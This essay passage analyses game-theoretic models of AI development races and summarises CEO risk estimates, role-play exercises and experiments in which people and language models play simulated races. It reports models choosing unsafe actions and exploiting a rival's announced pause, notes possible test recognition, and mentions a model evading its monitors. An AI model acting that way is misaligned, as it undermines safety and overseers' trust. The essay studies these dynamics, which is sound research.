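The models disagree about who suffers in a disaster, what the winner gets and whether additional competitors make things worse.

| Model | Who suffers in a disaster | What competitors race for | Effect of more competitors |
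|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Everyone | One team wins | Usually more danger |
| Polborn | Everyone | One winner, or larger shares for the strong | Less danger beyond two, if the prize is modest |
| Stafford and colleagues | Both states, or only the one at fault | One state wins | The main patterns remain |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Everyone | Reaching AGI first | More danger |
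| Han and colleagues | Only the unsafe developer | Profits each round and a final prize | Unsafe development spreads more easily |
| Gan | Every lab | A prize that favours early arrival | Each lab races harder |

The clearest disagreement is about whether more competitors increase the danger, and Polborn is on both sides of it as a co-author of the Chicago paper. In Polborn's earlier model, the lowest sustainable risk with π = 0.1 and α = 30 falls from 42% with two players to 32% with five and 21% with ten. It falls because a slight advantage is less likely to beat nine rivals than one, while a player who causes a catastrophe dies however many others do. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team's own carelessness hurts it only if it wins, so a team with many rivals has less reason to be careful. More competitors therefore plausibly mean more danger in a race where only the first system matters,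 but this is much less certain if every company's system can cause a catastrophe.

The conclusion that a decisive prize is dangerous is more robust. The danger appears in Polborn's model when a small lead settles the contest, in the teams' race when cutting corners matters more than skill, and in the repeated race when the prize is close. Polborn's result doesn't require a single winner. It also holds if competitors divide the benefits, provided that a slightly stronger technology earns a much larger share. If leading AI companies expect to share the market fairly evenly, they have less reason to cut corners than if they expect the first to reach some milestone to take nearly all of it.

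All of these models also assume that competitors can gain by being less careful, which need not always be true. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms may rush to deploy when the first mover has an advantage, but that each may also hold back and wait for a rival to take the risk of experimenting first. Polborn considers a version in which strengthening the technology costs money. Players who care much less about the prize may then strengthen it less than the most eager player does, and if the cost is high enough, a decisive contest no longer guarantees complete recklessness.

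In Gan's model, going slowly improves safety because safety research continues in the meantime. But if nobody learned anything during the delay and the danger came only from having powerful systems in use, a slower transition would prolong exposure to the same danger.

Competitors can cut corners on safety whether a disaster would harm everyone or only the competitor that causes it. Stafford and colleagues find the same main patterns in both cases, except that when only the competitor responsible is harmed, a leader doesn't have to deploy early to prevent a rival's disaster. A game of chicken is also more likely in that case, because a competitor that holds back is safe from the disaster.

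The repeated race with a near prize can illustrate this with one change, which is not in the paper. Suppose the risk of disaster is 10% and a disaster carries a penalty of 8, on top of the lost prize. If only the unsafe developer suffers, T is 0.55, R is 0.5, S is 0 and P is −0.125, so the game is chicken. If the winner's disaster harms both developers equally, S falls to −0.8 and the other payoffs stay the same. A developer with an unsafe rival now does worse by holding back than by being unsafe too, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

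## What happens when competitors disagree about the danger?

In most of these models, the competitors differ in how much they want to win but agree on the odds of disaster. Real developers disagree about those odds, and the one with the lowest estimate tends to set the pace of the race, even if nobody wants a disaster.

In the earlier model, a safe victory is worth 1, a rival's safe victory −1 and catastrophe −10, and the danger is the same whether one side races or both do. If one developer puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%, the first sees a prisoner's dilemma and races whatever the other does. The second sees a stag hunt and would pause if its rival did. But it knows the rival won't, so it races too, because it expects −2 from racing and −2.8 from holding back. If the true risk is 20%, both developers average −2, when a joint pause would have given each of them 0.

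If pausing alone made the world safer, as in chicken, the worried developer might hold back and leave the technology to the developer that thinks it needs the least care. Beliefs matter in a similar way in Polborn's model, where the player who most wants the prize sets the pace for everyone. Underestimating a small risk by half has nearly the same effect there as wanting the prize twice as much.

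Worried people can also leave the race. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". A company that loses such people becomes a little less worried on average. But that same week OpenAI's board gained Paul Christiano, who expects that without better safety methods, people will permanently lose control of superintelligence. Worry leads some people to leave these companies and others to join them, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

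### The unilateralist's curse

The lowest estimate of the danger can determine what happens even without rivalry. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members care only about the common good. Each member could carry out a project alone and relies on their own estimate of its value. The project goes ahead if even one estimate is favourable, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic member.

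Suppose an AI project has a true value of −1, meaning the world would be better off without it. Five developers independently estimate that value, and their errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. A developer goes ahead if its estimate is above 0, which requires overestimating the value by more than one standard deviation and has a probability of about 16%. The probability that all five refrain is 0.841⁵, or 42%, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is 58%.

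| Developers able to go ahead | Probability that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

Nobody in this example is selfish or biased. The average estimate is −1, which is correct, but the highest of five estimates averages about +0.16. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

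If each developer also gains a private benefit of 0.5 from going ahead, it will do so whenever its estimate is above −0.5. The probability that at least one of the five goes ahead then rises to 84%.

The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. AI developers read the same research and hire from each other, so their mistakes probably overlap. If all five always made the same mistake, the probability would drop to 16%, but they could no longer catch the mistake by comparing their judgments.

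Sharing estimates helps a great deal when errors are independent. If the five developers averaged their estimates and acted together, they would go ahead only about 1% of the time, compared with about 3% under a majority vote. Developers that can't communicate can still demand a more favourable estimate before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four agents should act only if its estimate is above about 1, rather than above 0, if projects are as likely to be good as bad and vary as much as the errors do. For a project truly worth −1, this cuts the probability of a mistake from about half to 9%. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, similarly argues that the curse isn't a problem for every kind of agent, since agents who know they are fallible can allow for this.

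All of these remedies require the most optimistic developer to take part, but it may be the least willing to because it thinks its project is excellent.

The curse also works in reverse when any one developer can block a joint action. Suppose a pause is truly worth +1 but needs all five developers to agree. With the same errors, the probability that at least one wrongly refuses is again 58%.

Bostrom and colleagues point out, as an objection to their own advice, that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who ignored their peers. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, the adviser from the missile crisis, who later leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to those documents presumably thought that leaking them was wrong. The objection is a good reason not to apply the principle everywhere, but a weaker reason for one developer to risk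 everyone's lives, because nobody could learn from that mistake and try again.

### When does openness make a race safer?

Competitors can also be uncertain about each other's capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines whether a race is safer when competitors know who is ahead, as does its preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022). Both versions build on *Racing to the Precipice*. Two competitors again choose how much speed to sacrifice for safety, but luck now affects who wins. Decisiveness, m, measures how much a small lead matters. A competitor that is ahead by 0.1, after allowing for its precautions, wins 62% of the time when m is 5 and 73% of the time when m is 10.

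What each side knows about capabilities affects how careful it is:

- If neither side knows any capability, including its own, both take the same precautions.
- If each side knows only its own capability, a strong one takes more care because it will probably win anyway, and a weak one cuts corners.
- If both sides know both capabilities, they take great care when they are far apart and very little when they are nearly level.

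The difference can be large. The risk has an exact formula in the extreme case where the higher score always wins. The table assumes an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 3. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a competitor's score.

| What the competitors know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% |
| Only their own | 13% |
| Both | 27% |

The danger comes from close races when both competitors' capabilities are public, and from weak winners when they are private. A weak competitor can win only if its rival is even weaker, which is less common than a close race when capabilities vary this much, so secrecy is safer here.

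Luck can reverse this result. In the main example, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is more dangerous than secrecy when m is above about 6, but safer when m is lower and luck matters more. Competitors then gain less by cutting corners, and they soon stop if they can see a wide gap between them. Under secrecy, a weak competitor never learns that it is far behind, so it keeps taking risks.

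Under the model's payoffs, decisiveness also greatly affects the risk when two competitors know they are exactly level. With an enmity of 0.9, they take every precaution when m is 2, but the risk is 56% when m is 5 and 78% when m is 10.

It is hard to know how decisive the AI race is, meaning how likely a small lead is to settle it. The 2022 draft suggests that the race will be more decisive if progress comes mainly from using more computing power with known methods, and less decisive if researchers still have to find the right algorithm. Publishing exact capabilities would be riskier in the first case. A developer that wrongly thinks a small lead will settle the race will take less care than it should.

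The published version gives historical examples. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", which might have discouraged the United States if he had been able to prove it. Instead, the US Air Force privately overestimated the Soviet arsenal, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and it too set off a race. These cases fit the model, but they are better evidence of how fast states raced than of which precautions they dropped.

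In both versions, the competitors agree on how dangerous a given lack of precautions is. Sharing evidence about the danger is therefore different from revealing who is ahead, and it could reduce the unilateralist's curse even in a very decisive race. In practice, the two can be hard to separate. A developer that reports that its new model can evade its monitors warns rivals of the danger, but also reveals how capable the model is.

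Emery-Xu and colleagues let the two sides differ in how bad they consider a disaster. They suggest, by analogy with research on military casualties, that autocracies may mind a disaster less than democracies do. If so, a democracy takes less care when competing with an autocracy than with another democracy. A competitor that underestimates the danger could likewise lead a more worried rival to take less care.

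### The odds that company heads give

Dario Amodei has given the highest figure among the heads of the leading companies. At a conference on 17 September 2025, he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, September 2026) still gave Amodei's range as 10% to 25%, and gave Elon Musk's as 10% to 20%. Musk, who founded xAI, said in July 2025 that AI would most likely be good, but that if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

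Sam Altman told TMZ on 30 July 2026 that the odds of AI wiping out humanity were "very low", but declined to give a number or even a range (*OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity*, 2026). Google's Sundar Pichai hasn't given a number in these reports either. In a 2025 podcast, he called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but argued that people become more likely to rally against it as it rises, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). As with the drivers in chicken, that works only if people judge the danger correctly.

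Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, who has since founded AMI Labs, as saying that catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". It also notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Altman and Amodei may disagree less than their answers suggest, because TMZ asked Altman about AI wiping out humanity, while Amodei's answer covered the broader possibility of things going really badly. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, says that people who give such numbers are reporting a gut feeling.

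The estimates also depend on how people build AI. Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but doesn't run the company, said in November 2026 that building it as quickly and easily as possible would make an AI takeover "something like a coin flip". *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that he also saw perhaps a 20% chance that within a year AI would kill or enslave people, or otherwise end normal life.

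A developer who gives a high estimate of the risk won't necessarily stop. Amodei said "We need to slow down" in an interview published on 13 September 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Less than two months later, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that the company was developing AI twice as fast as in the previous year. Amodei might not trust rivals to slow down too. A single figure for the overall risk also doesn't show who the speaker expects to cause the catastrophe. Someone could give their own company a one-in-four chance of winning the race, put the risk at 10% if it wins and 30% if a rival does, and arrive at 25% overall. That person would see racing as a way to reduce the risk.

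### "Safer if we do it"

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considers why company heads who know about the danger still carry on. The suggested reasons include commercial pressure, the thought that someone else would build superintelligence anyway, and each company's belief that humanity will be better off if that company builds it first. That belief has shaped the industry. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal and distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic and later xAI.

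A simple example shows how this can happen without greed or enmity. Suppose one developer working alone would have a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, and each additional developer in the race adds 2 percentage points to everyone's risk by making them all rush. Only the first system matters, and every developer is equally likely to build it. Each new developer believes it is careful enough that its own risk is only a quarter of anyone else's.

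| Developer deciding whether to join | Risk it expects if it stays out | Risk it expects if it joins | Actual risk after it joins, if all are equally careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 10% | 7.5% | 12% |
| Third | 12% | 10.5% | 14% |
| Fourth | 14% | 13% | 16% |
| Fifth | 16% | 15.3% | 18% |

If the fifth developer joins, for instance, it puts the risk at 18% for each of its four rivals and 4.5% for itself, for an average of 15.3%. Each developer joins to make the world safer, but together they raise the risk from 10% to 18%. A reckless developer would have done the same. Unlike a king of the ashes, though, the confident developer would welcome a rival's victory if it expected that victory to be safe.

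Such confidence may be correct. If the fifth developer really is four times as careful as the others, joining cuts the risk from 16% to 15.3%, and staying out would have been a mistake. But the second, third and fourth developers joined for the same reason and were wrong. If the careful developer had been the only one, the risk would have been 2.5%.

The argument can't be correct for all five developers at once. When a developer drops out, one of its rivals wins instead, so joining can reduce the risk only if the developer is safer than its rivals are on average. Several of the five could be, if one of the others were very careless, but all five can't be. With two developers, at most one can be right. Joining also adds haste, so being slightly safer than average isn't enough.

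A developer's confidence in its own caution is also weak evidence that it is careful. If many equally careful people misjudge how careful they are, those who overrate themselves most will be the most eager to start a company. The unilateralist's curse applies here too, but the error is in people's judgment of themselves.

Small risks that each developer finds acceptable can also add up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest risk of extinction someone would accept to go ahead with AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Häggström points out that if every company applied such a limit to each new release, extinction would become more likely than not after a few dozen releases. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, this would take 35 releases, or seven from each of five companies. The total risk would be lower if the releases shared the same underlying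 danger, because surviving the early ones would be some evidence that the later ones were safe.

Observers can test a developer's sincerity by checking whether it helps its rivals to be careful. A developer that mainly fears a careless rival should want to share its safety methods, even if doing so shrinks its lead, because it would then have less to fear from losing. A developer that mainly wants the rewards of winning has less reason to share them, although it might still do so to protect itself from a catastrophe or to improve its reputation.

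## How do people and AI models behave in experimental races?

Nearly all the predictions so far come from working out what competitors should do, given their payoffs and beliefs. Researchers have also put people and AI models into artificial races and recorded what they do. These races are short, the stakes are small, and most aren't games of chicken, but they can show whether players respond to danger and to each other as the theory predicts.

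### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran an online experiment that 340 people completed. Each person played a company racing against one other company for "technological supremacy". The game is a short version of the repeated race between safe and unsafe developers described earlier.

In every round, each player chooses Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. A Safe move advances that player's company 1 step, and an Unsafe move advances it 1.5 steps. The players split 4 points in proportion to how far each moved that round, and a player who chose Safe loses 1 point. Two Safe players therefore earn 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earn 2 each. If their choices differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

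The race has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, or the players split them if they are tied.

The winner then enters a lottery and may lose everything earned in the race. The chance of losing is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30% chance of losing everything. If players are tied, each faces a separate lottery. A loser faces none. A hundred points were worth £2, the same as the fixed fee for the 20-minute session.

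Two players who are always Safe average 59 points each, 9 from the rounds and 50 from the prize. If one is always Unsafe and the other always Safe, the Safe player gets 5.4, while the Unsafe player gets 121.6 if it survives the lottery. Two players who are always Unsafe get 68 each if they survive. Allowing for the lottery gives these average payoffs:

| Maximum risk | Unsafe against Safe (T) | Both Safe (R) | Safe against Unsafe (S) | Both Unsafe (P) | Game |
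|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 59 | 5 | 61 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 49 | 59 | 5 | 27 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12 | 59 | 5 | 7 | Stag hunt |

This game can't be chicken at any maximum risk, because chicken requires both T above R and S above P. T is above R only if the maximum risk is below about 51%, and S is above P only if it is above about 92%.

Only the winner faces the danger, whereas drivers in chicken crash together. But sharing the danger wouldn't turn this game into chicken. If a single lottery decided both players' fate, a Safe player with an Unsafe rival would face the same risk as two Unsafe players and have much less to gain by surviving. The worst possible result is to earn nothing from the race, and a Safe player who loses already earns almost nothing.

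Because players can also respond to each other, Fernández Domingos and Han add the copying strategy from the earlier repeated race, which starts Safe, and a variant that starts Unsafe. With these strategies available, always playing Safe is never an equilibrium, even when the maximum risk is 90%. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and one player is always Safe. A rival who plays Unsafe once and Safe from then on wins by half a step. The rival's risk is a ninth of 90%, or 10%, and its average payoff is about 99, instead of the 59 it would get by always playing Safe.

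When the maximum risk is 10% or 60%, the equilibrium is for both players to choose Unsafe throughout. At 90%, both start with Safe and then copy each other, so both stay Safe. A player who uses this copying strategy against a rival who always chooses Unsafe falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there. In a nine-round race, that player earns 16.6 points, compared with an average of 6.8 for keeping level with the rival, because only the rival enters the lottery. Choosing to come second in this way is the closest the game comes to swerving in chicken.

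### What people did

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time on average when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. In a comparison planned in advance, Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups, even though a winner who chose Unsafe at the average rate had about a one-in-three chance of losing everything in the 60% group and about a one-in-two chance in the 90% group.

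Players in the 10% group were more reckless by about a third of a standard deviation, but the lower risk may not have been the reason. The researchers added this group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. The difference is not statistically significant in a regression that adjusts for nationality and other characteristics.

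Before the race, each person also chose one of six gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. This choice did not predict how often they played Unsafe. The result does not support the idea that reckless racers are simply people who like gambling, though a single gamble for about a pound is a crude measure of attitude to risk.

The rival's behaviour mattered more. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, which is equivalent to going from a 50% chance to a 70% chance. The link is less certain than it sounds, because some pairs may simply be more reckless than others. The regression that the researchers had planned in advance accounts for this. In that regression, the link was weaker for players who had just chosen Safe, and it narrowly missed statistical significance.

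If people do match their rivals, they are doing the opposite of what a driver in chicken should do. But matching is sensible given this experiment's payoffs, at least when the risk is high. The result suggests that people will match a reckless rival when the game rewards matching, but it can't show whether the race between real AI companies does.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, a barely significant effect. Players who had just chosen Unsafe showed no such pattern. In a simpler regression that ignores these distinctions, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, perhaps because Unsafe moves had put them ahead. The researchers also found these patterns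 by exploring the data after their planned comparisons had failed, which makes chance findings more likely.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) put seven language models into the same race, each against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano (17%), Claude Sonnet 5 (22%), Claude Opus 5 (33%) and GPT-5.4-nano (54%) chose it less often. Gemini 3 Flash (73%) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (83%) chose it more often, with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite between them. Five of the seven models are small, cheap versions, although the paper's subtitle calls them "frontier" models.

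The table shows how people and five of the AI models responded to the maximum risk over whole races, excluding the first round for people. The top row is a prediction that assumes players tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most.

| | Unsafe at 10% risk | Unsafe at 60% risk | Unsafe at 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
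| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

None of the models came close to the predicted collapse in Unsafe play at 90% risk. The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, while the two GPT models hardly responded to it.

Claude Opus 5, which isn't in the table, chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when the risk was high. That is close to ideal for a player facing a copy of itself, because two players who choose Unsafe average slightly more than two who choose Safe at 10%, and far less at the higher risks. Opus 5 might do worse against a different model, which would be less likely than a copy to reach the same conclusion.

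People also varied more than the models did. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening moves into eleven common patterns, and people showed all eleven. Every run by Opus 5 fell into one of two patterns, both of which began with both players choosing Safe. If many companies relied on the same model for strategic advice, almost all of them might be cautious, or almost all might be reckless.

The researchers' instructions to some models included a sentence about the attitude to risk of the executive they were playing. Changing this sentence from the most cautious description to the most daring raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that wanted a reckless agent could probably get one by asking, so a model's behaviour without such instructions is a poor guide to what it would do for a company determined to win.

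Theoretical models differ on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, and this experiment does little to settle the question. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. The experiment had only ten races for each AI model at each combination of risk and group size. Adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so any difference between group sizes could have several causes.

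It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested understanding in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that wasn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly predicted how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated the expected payoff correctly only 17% of the time. Larger models may do much better. Still, a model can make plausible moves without working out their consequences, and some of the people may have done the same.

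### When the game really is chicken

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in chicken and five other games. GPT-5.1 turned a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short stories, including 379 games of chicken, 490 prisoner's dilemmas and 317 stag hunts. In one of the prisoner's dilemmas, a company must choose whether to finish its safety work or rush out a system for managing power grids, while a rival faces the same choice. A model reads the story from each side and chooses an action for each, normally without seeing numerical payoffs.

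GPT-5.1 invented the payoffs in these stories. It also labeled each risk involving several actors as a possible fit for three of the six games on average, though it was instructed to be generous. The benchmark can show how models behave in a story written as a game of chicken, but not how often real situations have that structure.

Cobben and colleagues count a pair of choices as a success if it gives the two sides the highest total payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, both sides must hold back to achieve this. The same is usually true in chicken, but in about 39% of the stories the total is at least as high if only one side yields. The table gives the average for all 15 models and the results for six of them.

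| Model | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 77% | 47% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91% | 18% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87% | 8% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 54% | 2% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 27% | 85% |

DeepSeek V3.2 almost never reached the best outcome in the prisoner's dilemma but usually did in chicken, roughly as one would expect of a self-interested player trying to avoid a crash. In the drivers' game, for example, two self-interested drivers who choose at random both swerve 81% of the time. A high score in chicken is therefore weak evidence that a model cares about the other side. Claude Opus 4.5's 98% in the prisoner's dilemma is better evidence, because a selfish player would always press on in that game.

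In the stag hunt, a player has a reason to keep racing only if they distrust the other player. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 31% of stag hunts, even though it was playing against a copy of itself.

In a further test of six models, both sides went straight in 6% of the chicken stories. This rose to 26% when each side received a message saying that the other intended to swerve, and to 38% when each heard that the other had signed a binding contract to swerve. Many of the models went straight because they saw a chance to win. The contract test is rather artificial, because each side is still free to go straight despite the contract its rival has heard about. But the situation in the message test could easily arise in practice. If two AI companies each announced a pause to reassure the other, each might see an opportunity to get ahead.

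Presentation also affected the models' choices. When the researchers added the numerical payoffs to the stories, success in chicken and the prisoner's dilemma fell by about 11 percentage points. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, models made the selfish choice in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. An experiment that looks like a game may therefore make models seem more ruthless than they would be in a realistic setting. The researchers found signs that models recognised the stories as tests in only 0.34% of the written reasoning they examined, though a model can recognise a test without writing it down.

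### Intelligence Rising

Players in all these experiments choose between two actions, whereas players of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the race to advanced AI, can attempt almost anything. Its organisers developed the first structured version in 2019, after two years of looser trials. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

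A typical game has 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and the others play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents about two years. In a turn, a team chooses up to two policies and decides how to spend its research effort, and it can keep some of these choices secret. A facilitator then decides the results. Towards the end, one or more teams may be able to deploy an AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A dice roll usually determines whether the AI is safe.

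The evidence is mainly the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Each of them reread their own records and listed what they had learned, and the three then sorted their answers into themes together. The paper therefore reports what was "common" or happened in "quite a few games", mostly without counts. Facilitators also judge the results of players' actions during the game, so their expectations could have influenced the events they later reported.

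No team ever delayed deploying its AI because of immediate worries about safety, although the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. At least 39 of the 43 games included experts in AI or its governance, so ignorance of the danger probably doesn't explain this. Teams playing companies often spent much of the game telling others how important safety was and then cut corners at the end.

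The rules are probably part of the reason. Teams have victory conditions, and the game is nearly over when they decide whether to deploy, so a team that waits may never get another chance. A bad dice roll gives the players an unhappy ending but does them no real harm, so someone who would refuse a 20% risk with the real world might be willing to take it in a game, if only to see what happens. The observation is a warning about what people may do under pressure at the end of a race, but weak evidence of how often real leaders would do it.

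In the few games in which teams agreed to slow down or to develop the AI jointly, at least one team usually cheated. Negotiations that began late, under time pressure, seldom produced terms both governments could accept.

In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI, for example by hacking its research. Some conflicts involved armies and, in a few games, nuclear weapons. These players seem to have preferred a dangerous fight to yielding and letting a rival win, as a king of the ashes would. Some, though, may have thought the attack would succeed with little harm to themselves.

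Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that the losing side could see a rival's victory as a threat to its existence. They came to believe that a good ending often depends on an agreement that lets the loser keep its independence and form of government. Such an agreement would raise the payoff S, making losing more bearable than fighting. But the loser would have to trust a rival that had just become far more powerful, and the facilitators think that making the promise credible would require each side to let the other inspect some of its most secret work.

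## Does chicken explain what AI companies do?

Chicken explains only a little of what the leading AI companies have done. They have paused without giving their rivals any obvious advantage, and they try harder to look careful than to look unstoppable. Their published policies fit a stag hunt better than chicken, although companies in a prisoner's dilemma could have written similar ones.

### What each game predicts

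Outsiders can't see payoffs, but each game implies behaviour that they might be able to see.

| Game | When a rival is sure to race | When a rival reliably pauses | What a company would want to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Pause | Race | That it can't stop |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | Race | That it would accept a rule binding everyone |
| Stag hunt | Race | Pause | That it will pause if the others do |
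| Harmony | Pause | Pause | Nothing in particular |

A company that calls for a rule binding everyone could be playing chicken, the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt, because in all three both sides prefer a joint pause to a joint race. The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ only in what a company does once its rivals have reliably paused, and no leading company's rivals have done that yet. This makes it easier to check whether the companies are playing chicken than to tell the other two games apart.

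If a company pauses while a rival races, the game could be chicken or harmony, depending on why the company paused. In chicken, it pauses because it expects the rival to keep racing, and it would have raced if the rival had paused. The rival should also gain from the pause.

### The fear of Google

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public many of the emails about the company's founding. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. A month later Altman proposed a laboratory that would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". In February 2016 Musk told the other founders that if Google's DeepMind won, it would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy".

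The founders soon had the same fear about each other. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, told Musk that OpenAI existed partly to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", and that the structure he wanted could let him become the dictator.

In chicken, a player who expects the other to go straight should swerve. OpenAI's founders instead took Google's progress as a reason to enter the race. Their emails are good evidence of enmity, but in these passages they never say they would prefer ruin to a Google victory. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), quotes a remark Altman made shortly before co-founding OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Someone who believed that AI was coming anyway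 and that Google would handle it badly could join the race without being a king of the ashes.

Musk's later account of founding xAI has the same structure. In June 2025 he recalled "dragging my feet" on AI for years because he feared making *The Terminator* come true, then deciding that it was happening regardless and that it was better to take part than to watch. He treated the certainty that others would go ahead as a reason to stop swerving, which makes sense only if staying out does little to prevent the crash.

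In its 2018 charter, OpenAI even promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. Publishing a promise to yield would be strange in a game of chicken, because it encourages rivals to keep going. But OpenAI kept the right to decide which rivals qualified, so the promise committed it to very little.

### Promises that depend on rivals

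In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that says which safeguards its more dangerous models need. A new clause allowed the company to adjust those requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promised to keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

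The framework was still in use more than a year later. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach to severe risks, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* used it to classify a new model. But OpenAI had said in August that it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may not last.

The clause lets OpenAI become less careful when a rival does, as the teams do in *Racing to the Precipice*. A driver in chicken would instead become more careful. But the conditions limit how far OpenAI can go. If two companies both kept the promise to stay stricter than the other, neither could loosen its safeguards.

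Anthropic made a bigger change. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it blames a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Similarly, in Polborn's model, the most eager player's preferences determine everyone's level of risk.

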